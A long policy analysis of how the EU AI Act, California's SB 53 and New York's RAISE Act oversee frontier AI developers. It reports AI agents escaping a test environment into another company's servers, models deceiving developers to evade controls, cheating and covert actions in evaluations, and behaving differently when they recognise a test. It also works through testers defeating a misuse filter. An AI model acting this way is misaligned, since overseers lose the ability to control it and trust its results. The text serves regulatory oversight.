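The company explains in a Model Report for the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

The company must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can send the report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office regards it as acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so officials may read the company's justification for releasing a model after customers have started using it.

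Monitoring continues as long as the model is on the market. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to include data on real-world use in risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, the company must also give independent researchers free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company generally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

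If new information undermines the reasons for release, the company must update the Model Report. For its most capable models, it must in any case send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines of two to 15 days.

### A hypothetical cyber case

Suppose a signatory plans to release a model that is good at programming. Every number in this example is invented.

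The company's framework defines two cyber tiers. A model reaches the lower tier if it completes, without human help, at least half of 50 simulated attacks on ordinary company networks. It reaches the upper tier if it completes at least a fifth of 20 attacks on well-defended infrastructure. At the lower tier the company will add safeguards against misuse, and at the upper tier it will not release the model. The safeguards apply from a score of 35%, which is 15 percentage points below the lower tier, to allow for better tools that users may build after release (10 points) and weaknesses in the test (5 points).

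The main scenario is a criminal group with little expertise that uses the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. The company's team tests a version without refusal training, which completes 14 of the 50 attacks. An external evaluator spends four weeks testing the same version with better software for planning and retrying, and the model completes 19. It completes none of the 20 harder attacks.

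The company has to take the higher result seriously, because an attacker could build similar software. Fifty tasks are also a small sample. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 50), or about 0.07, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 51%. The model's true success rate could be just above the tier's threshold even though the measured score is 12 points below it. The company therefore treats the model as having reached the lower tier.

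A company's safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins. Under the framework, the company can release its model only if testers who try to defeat the filter succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. They succeed in 12 of 400, or 3%, so the company cannot release the model yet. After the company trains the filter further, they succeed in 3 of 400, or 0.75%.

That passes the company's rule, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.9925^100, or about 53%. The company therefore suspends an account after its third blocked attempt, which cuts the chance to 1 − 0.9925^3, or about 2.2% per account. It checks customers' identities to keep attackers from opening new accounts, and offers the unfiltered version only to vetted security firms.

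The company judges the risk acceptable with these safeguards and releases the model. The Model Report contains the two test scores, the evaluator's report and a description of the filter's first failure. It also lists events that would undermine the decision, such as the discovery of a new way to bypass the filter.

Three months later, outside researchers publish better software, and with it the model completes 27 of the 50 attacks, or 54%. The safeguards for the lower tier are already in place because of the margin. The model now also completes 2 of the 20 harder attacks, half the number that would put it in the upper tier. The company repeats the full assessment, updates its Model Report and keeps the model on the market while monitoring it more closely.

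A competitor could have set its lower tier at 60% with a margin of 10 points. It would then have released the same model with no cyber filter, because 38% is below the resulting cutoff of 50%, and it would have complied with its own framework. To object, the AI Office would have to show that the threshold or margin was not appropriate to the risk.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to models with public weights, reasoning that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. It also acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available, and that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow later.

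The Code has no provision under this name, though two of its exemptions rest on similar reasoning. One covers models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and the other lifts the security duties from a model weaker than a downloadable one. Neither lets a company justify its own risks by pointing to a dangerous competitor, because the first requires a reference model with acceptable risks and the second does not affect the duty to prevent misuse.

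Marginal-risk clauses appear instead in companies' own frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

The case for such a clause is that a company may not improve safety by holding back alone. If criminals can already use a competitor's unguarded model, adding a filter to another model mostly sends customers to the competitor. This argument holds only if the two models are equivalent and the harm does not grow with the number of suppliers.

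The case against judging a model by the risk it adds to existing models is that small increases accumulate. If five companies release models in turn and each adds 10% to the risk it finds, total risk rises by 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), even though each company can truthfully call its contribution small. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could collectively weaken standards.

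At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE. The German trade publication Digital Magazin reports that the office's account of the meeting, published on 3 August, included strict requirements on evidence and procedure. Digital Magazin adds that the office had not yet settled on a method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

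The office's statement is guidance, and a company could challenge its reading in court, but the Code's wording supports that reading. A signatory must judge the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, so another company's recklessness can be at most part of the justification for that judgment.

### Who inside the company owns the risk

Companies also have to decide which of their people answer for these judgments. Commitment 8 of the Code divides the work into four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a company has met the duty to assign them if it follows an arrangement like this one:

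| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run the research or products that create the risk |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board |

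In the cyber case, the head of product would be responsible for the risk and have a commercial reason to prefer the company team's 28% to the evaluator's 38%. A separate executive would monitor the head of product's judgment, and an auditor would check for the board whether the process had worked. The Code also requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for each role. Small companies can use simpler arrangements.

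The European Commission published its interpretation of these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on 28 October 2026. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8 and relates it to practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification, and offers priorities and a detailed checklist. These recommendations create no new duties, but companies can reasonably expect the AI Office's questions to resemble the checklist.

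Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' published frameworks in 2025. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. A company may have such an officer without mentioning it in its framework. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a function could continuously monitor fast-changing models and examine governance as well as technical controls. Because internal auditors work for the company, they can supplement outside evaluation but not replace it.

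### What California and New York require instead

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address many of the same subjects through a framework that each large developer must write, publish and follow. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, how the company reviews its assessments before deployment, and how it takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice.

| Step | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
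|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four mandatory risks, plus any others the company identifies | Catastrophic risk as the statute defines it; manipulation is not listed |
| Thresholds | Company sets measurable tiers and justifies them | Company sets them and describes its approach |
| Safety margin | Required | Not required |
| Quality of tests | Standards for rigour, elicitation, staff, time and access | None |
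| Outside evaluator | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose the extent of any involvement |
| Release decision | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable | Company follows its own framework |
| Responsibility | Four roles | Company describes its internal governance |

In the cyber case, a California developer could have relied on its own team's 28% figure, hired no outside evaluator and released the model without a filter. This would be lawful if the developer had promised nothing more in its framework and its public statements were accurate.

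Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a breach of a loosely worded framework. The New York legislature's original bill set a firmer rule, prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act contains no such ban.

One practical strength of the state laws is that they require developers to publish their frameworks. EU signatories must publish only a summary of theirs, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

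### The dispute over self-set thresholds

Defenders of self-set thresholds argue that a government could not write good ones today because the tests go out of date quickly. If a law had named the 50 simulated attacks in the cyber case, models might complete nearly all of them within a year, and the threshold would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. A company that passed an outdated official test could also claim that it had done everything the law required. Martino Lena, though critical of the developers' discretion, calls it overly optimistic to expect regulators to fix safety standards and suggests that this may be the wrong target. Differences between companies' thresholds also have some value, since one company's stricter commitment is evidence that others could adopt it.

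Critics argue that companies setting their own risk limits have an incentive to make them lenient, because strict limits would reduce revenue. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French organisation SaferAI, give the most detailed evidence that this weakens the frameworks. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, or phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

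These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The criteria build on an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the assessors. The assessors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks date from before the Commission could fine anyone, so current versions may be better.

They found that a company adopting its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Technical difficulty therefore explains only part of the gap, even if aviation is an unfair standard.

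Companies know best how to measure what their models can do, but that knowledge does not settle how much risk the public should bear. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying on its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot show whether such a decision is right, because the decision is partly a judgment about values.

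She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life when developers make such judgments. Companies would have to state their choice and reasons at each point. Officials could then see which company was the outlier, though the proposal would not forbid a lax threshold.

The Code gives the AI Office some grounds for going further. Its glossary defines best practice as what providers accept among themselves, and signatories must often do better than that. If most providers set their cyber tier near 50%, one that chose 60% would have to justify the difference. This comparison would not reveal a problem if all providers loosened their thresholds together, which is why the office's strict reading of marginal-risk clauses matters.

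Regulators could also measure the risks themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that 46% of the risk-assessment provisions it examined place the duty on a public authority, and Britain accounts for the largest share. A public body has no product to sell, but it needs access to the models and enough specialists to test them. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, and in 2026 the office had 38 people working on AI safety.

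## How a regulator finds out about a breach

Most of what a regulator knows about a frontier developer comes from the developer. Signatories of the Code of Practice send the AI Office their frameworks and Model Reports, and large developers send California regular summaries of the risks of using models internally. A company that has broken a rule is unlikely to mention it in its own filing, so regulators also depend on incident reports, tips from employees and customers, and their power to demand answers.

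### Incident reports

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. It sets a separate reporting deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

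California and New York require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

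| Event | Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if theft of weights leads to death or injury, or the harm is catastrophic | 72 hours, on the same condition |
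| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, for injuries with the same causes or catastrophic damage | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | No separate category | 15 days | 72 hours |
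| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Incident reports go to the AI Office in the EU, the Office of Emergency Services in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The first report to the AI Office can be short, because the EU's Code of Practice requires updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

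The rules differ more in which incidents must be reported than in how quickly. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office if the breach was serious. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the company to evade its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer judges whether the breach meets those conditions before anyone else sees the facts. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act.

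The reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly may never learn of one, and its record will then look cleaner than a careful competitor's. An incident doesn't prove a breach, because a developer can follow every rule and still lose its weights to a skilled thief. A developer that skipped its safety tests may also go years without an accident, so incident reports are most useful as a reason for a regulator to start asking questions.

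California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The state exempts the reports from public records requests, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can know about a skipped test or a false statement long before it causes harm. The AI Office runs a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to model providers, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can submit a report in any EU language through a secure inbox, track its progress and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

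Anonymity offers limited protection when only five people knew about the skipped test. The AI Act therefore also applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. The directive bans retaliation against workers, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. An employer that dismisses such a person has to prove it had another reason.

SB 53 protects a narrower group: employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a frontier developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This part of the law does not cover contractors, and employees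 in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, so employees in New York also rely on their state's general law.

Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, and their employees may not be protected if they report a breach to a European regulator. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, to a federal authority and to certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. A safety researcher in San Francisco could use the anonymous tool to tell the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act, but couldn't count on SB 53 if the company identified them. It's also doubtful that the EU directive would help an employee with a California contract, since national courts in Europe apply it.

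### Complaints from companies that build on a model

A business that builds a product on someone else's model may notice that the documentation is wrong or missing. Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives such businesses the right to complain to the European Commission about any breach of the model provider's duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to show that they qualify, explain the alleged breach and attach evidence where possible.

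The channel isn't anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the accused company can access it when defending itself. A software firm whose whole product depends on one model will think hard before complaining about its supplier. The Commission can redact business secrets and generally shows the unredacted file only to outside lawyers and experts, but a complaint about a particular missing document may still identify the complainant.

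If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complaining firm's views before closing the case, which gives the firm some influence over that decision.

People who don't build on a model have no equivalent right. The AI Office's general complaints tool covers AI systems the office supervises, but not breaches of the model rules. An author who thinks a training summary is false can write to the Commission, but has no formal way to make it respond.

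### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 members and held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Under Article 90 the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but isn't being treated as a systemic-risk model. The alert must give the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then use any of its investigative powers, but doesn't have to.

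An alert from the panel is the one route that doesn't depend on an insider, a customer or the company. A panel member who studies a downloadable model could find that it gives competent help with a pathogen and raise the alarm without anyone's permission. Members have less evidence about closed models, though the panel can make a reasoned request for the Commission to demand information on its behalf.

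### Dialogue before formal demands

Article 89(1) gives the AI Office a general power to monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories follow the Code. Its mildest method is a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which it may open before sending a formal request for information. It has held such talks since 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them a "first tool of choice" that will, if anything, intensify now that formal powers exist.

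The advantage of dialogue is speed. Engineers can explain in an hour what lawyers would take weeks to put in writing, and a provider can correct a misunderstanding before it becomes a dispute. But in March 2026, when the office had no power to compel anyone, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Requests for information

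Under Article 91, the European Commission can formally request the documentation that providers must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

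Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though Mondaq notes that it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and obliges the provider to reply. Euractiv nevertheless describes a two-step practice, in which the Commission sends a second request if the company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores both. Ignoring the first request probably gives a company more time but leaves it with a poor defence.

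### The requests of August 2026

The first requests went out no later than 26 August 2026. In a Euractiv article of that date, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers "this week". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a spokesman's confirmation the same day. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right. That was a Saturday, and the date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen made that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions.

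One group of recipients develops some of the most advanced models. According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked them how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or an AI. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every leading developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

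The other group was companies that had not published a training summary or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. They had to provide the missing summaries and explain how they comply with the copyright rules. Euractiv counts more than 30 companies in this group alone, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave "more than 30" as the total for both subjects.

At first the Commission did not name the companies that had received its letters. Regnier described the letters as simple requests and declined to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October Virkkunen disclosed that both had. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the requests concerned the summer's hacking incidents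 and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office followed the intended sequence by reviewing voluntary disclosures before using its formal power.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). As of early December it had announced no finding of breach and no fine. Three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the replies were satisfactory.

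### When the Commission tests the model itself

A written reply is the company's own account, but *Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model directly after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. For a model with systemic risk, it can also evaluate the model to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first having to show that the company's answers were inadequate.

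*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets out the practical rules. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, since a company could otherwise formally comply with a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can ask for:

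- access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that ordinary business customers use;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it is running;
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees.

Each kind of access lets officials test different things. If a company states that its filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, officials can use the API to check whether the filter works, but they learn little about what the model could do without it. With employee-level access, they could test the version without refusal training, which the company's own evaluators are supposed to use. With the weights, they could also retrain the model slightly and see whether a dangerous ability returns.

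The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. A company that could read the test questions would learn what officials suspect, and could train the model to do well on those questions before the next round. Without the logs, however, the company can't easily check whether the evaluators made a mistake, and would have to dispute the results later using the documents in the file.

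The Commission can appoint independent experts to help the AI Office with this work. It can find them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint them directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain adequate security. The provider may object to an expert in writing.

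The independence test will be hard to apply because the people best at testing frontier models have often done so under contract to the developers. Excluding them all would leave few qualified candidates. The regulation treats such a contract as a factor to weigh rather than an automatic bar. This seems sensible, but it gives the company under investigation an argument against almost any experienced evaluator.

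The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings, and in urgent cases it can also order temporary measures at that stage. It is less certain how soon it can run demanding evaluations. In September it was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### On-site inspections under Article 75a

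Articles 89 to 92 do not let officials enter a developer's offices. The 2026 amendments added that power in Article 75a, but only for AI systems, meaning the products built on a model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Other authorities remain responsible for some fields, including law enforcement, border management and the courts.

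Within that remit, the office may carry out all necessary remote or on-site inspections, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Inspectors can interview people about the subject of the investigation. PPC Land also lists a power to seal, which in EU investigations means closing off rooms or records so nobody can alter them. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the proposed rights of access to premises, documents, employees and data with those in competition law.

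A chatbot and the model behind it can fall under different investigative rules, even when one company makes both. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises if it suspects that the chatbot unlawfully manipulates users, but it has to ask for documents or access if it suspects that the company never ran the model's required safety tests.

Inspectors investigating the chatbot might come across evidence about the model. In competition cases, the EU courts don't let the Commission use documents from an inspection for a different purpose, though it may open a new inquiry into something it happened to find. If the courts take the same view of the AI Act, an inspection could give the AI Office a lead and the questions to put in an Article 91 request.

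### What a US state can demand

SB 53 contains no counterpart to Articles 91 and 92, but California's attorney general already had general investigative powers. Before filing a suit, the office can send a company written questions and issue subpoenas requiring it to hand over documents, including internal emails and chat messages, or requiring witnesses to testify under oath. If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and there is no automatic fine. The judge will consider whether the inquiry is within the office's authority, the demand is definite enough and the material is reasonably relevant.

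New York's attorney general can also issue subpoenas before suing, under a long-standing statute on repeated or persistent fraud and illegality.

For some breaches, a subpoena is more useful than testing the model. If a company promised outside testing in its framework and then cancelled it to meet a launch date, the emails ordering the cancellation are stronger evidence than anything an evaluation could produce. The EU's power to test a model is more useful for finding out whether the model is dangerous or the company's own tests were weak. Neither state's frontier law gives officials a right to test a model, and a state would need to hire or borrow specialists to make use of its weights.

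### Staffing

Specialists are also scarce in Brussels. The AI Office has few safety staff, though Virkkunen told the European Parliament in a reply that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two units that matter most for model enforcement had 71 people in total when the powers began, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across both in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

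By a rough estimate, the office's 38 AI safety staff could test about nine models a year. This assumes that testing one model for the Code's four mandatory risks takes three specialists per risk for 20 working days, the period the Code suggests for companies' own tests, or 240 person-days in total. If each staff member could spend a quarter of a 220-day year on evaluations, the office would have 2,090 person-days. The same people also have to read Model Reports, respond to incidents and hold dialogues. Outside experts could help the office test more models, but it will still have to choose a few and rely on the companies' own accounts of the rest.

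If the AI Office evaluates only developers that have reported incidents, it gives other developers a reason to report less. Also evaluating some developers that have reported none would reduce that incentive, but it would use staff who could be examining known problems.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. The AI Act regulates models that providers place on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. A company that uses a model only for its own internal work can therefore stay outside the Act, as long as the work isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

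The main difficulty in applying the Act to the summer's incidents is probably that they happened during tests. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers them. The Act excludes testing, but not testing in real-world conditions, and a supposedly sealed test that reaches the open internet by accident doesn't fit clearly into either category. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen believes the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 gives her some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development. That duty is easiest to enforce when the company later sells the model, or already sells an earlier version of it in Europe.

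California's and New York's laws cover internal models more directly. Developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not the model is on sale, and large developers must send summaries of the risks of internal use. But companies write these summaries themselves, and no customer or outside researcher can check them against the model's behaviour. Employees are therefore the most likely source of contrary evidence, so the limits on who counts as a protected whistleblower matter most for internal models.

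### Developers outside the jurisdiction

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The representative keeps the documentation and answers the AI Office's questions, but can't make a parent company in Hangzhou or San Francisco hand over its weights. EU inspectors also have no right to search premises in those cities.

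The Commission has considerable leverage over a foreign developer that sells subscriptions in the EU, because the developer wants to keep its European customers. A company that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe has less to lose by ignoring the Commission's letters. But anyone can download its model, so the AI Office can test what the model does without the company's help. The office still won't see the training records, internal test results or any warnings that staff raised before release.

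US states have a similar problem. A California court can enforce a subpoena only against a company over which it has jurisdiction, and a developer with no office, staff or customers in the state could contest its jurisdiction. Even where the court has jurisdiction, foreign law may forbid the export of documents held abroad.

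## What evidence would show that a developer complied

Once a regulator has a developer's files, it must work out what they prove. The developer may need to support three separate claims: that it did what its documents describe, that its safety tests were sound, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can support one without the others. For example, a company might follow its framework exactly but use tests too weak to find a dangerous ability, or run excellent tests and then release a model that did badly on them.

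California's attorney general will care mostly about whether a developer's conduct matched its documents, while the AI Office can challenge all three claims. Some developers write one document for both authorities. OpenAI's May 2026 framework uses "systemic" risks to mean both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the AI Act, so the same sentence may have to satisfy both a California judge and the AI Office.

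An authority has to prove a breach before it can fine anyone, so keeping few records could help a company avoid a fine. The AI Act limits this advantage by making documentation itself a duty and by requiring providers outside the Code of Practice to show that their own methods are adequate.

### Whether the company did what it wrote

The best evidence of compliance is ordinary paperwork from the time of the decision. A signed decision record shows who approved a release, when, under which version of the framework, and what test results the approver had. Test logs show when each test ran and on which version of the model, and system logs show whether the filters were on after release. If the developer promised in its framework to use outside evaluators, contracts and emails show whether they did the work.

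If a company tests a model on 3 May, trains it for another week and releases it on 20 May, its account of the tests can be accurate and still describe a model that no customer uses. An investigator can catch this if the logs include a hash of the model's weights, a short code that is computed from the weights file and changes whenever the file does. An approval signed before the results came in would count heavily against the company, and so would a departure from the framework that the company left out of the yearly review the Code requires.

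Some departures are accidental. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. Classifiers are automated filters that screen a model's conversations. Anthropic then revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a company had promised continuous filtering, a gap like this would break the promise for most of a year, even while all its documents described the filter as working. A log of daily checks in which staff send known bad requests through the filter is therefore much better evidence than a policy that requires the filter.

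An outside reviewer could examine these records before any regulator asks for them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) considers reviews that assess whether a company adheres to its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is any good. It discusses who could do the review, what the reviewer could see, what to publish and when to do it, and outlines a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version of each choice. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to add costs and bring some risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

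A reviewer can check in an afternoon whether a company ran its tests every 90 days, but many frameworks also contain vaguer promises that are hard to check.

### Whether the tests were sound

A test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers did not try very hard to find it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 model than earlier ones and thought more effort could have produced higher scores. METR disclosed this itself, but a company's own report could leave it out. An investigator should therefore look for records of the hours and computing power spent, the software tools the model had, and any review of whether failed attempts were due to the model or the tools.

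METR asked for information of this sort when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. That review suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming, though it found many cases of cheating. The checklist answers are still only the company's own claims, but a regulator can compare them with the logs later.

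Selective reporting is harder to spot from outside. In the hypothetical cyber case, the model completes 38% of 50 simulated attacks, and the company must add safeguards if the score reaches 35%. Suppose 38% is the model's true rate and the company runs the test on five different sets of 50 tasks. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the lowest of the five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, or roughly 30%. If the company reports only that run, the published figure is genuine, but the company avoids the safeguards its own rule requires. A test plan dated before the first run and a log of every run, including abandoned ones, would expose this. Any test that appears in the plan but not in the report should prompt a question.

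Honest evidence can also be too weak to support a developer's conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed little catastrophic risk through the automation of AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the support for that conclusion inadequate. Part of the support came from a staff survey, and METR's own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

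The most awkward problem for testers is that a model may behave differently when it seems to recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained a version of o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may confound the results. A regulator therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement would persist outside the test. METR raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

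Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented industrial parallel. From 2009 to 2015 the company sold about 11 million cars worldwide with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The laboratory instruments were accurate, but the software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

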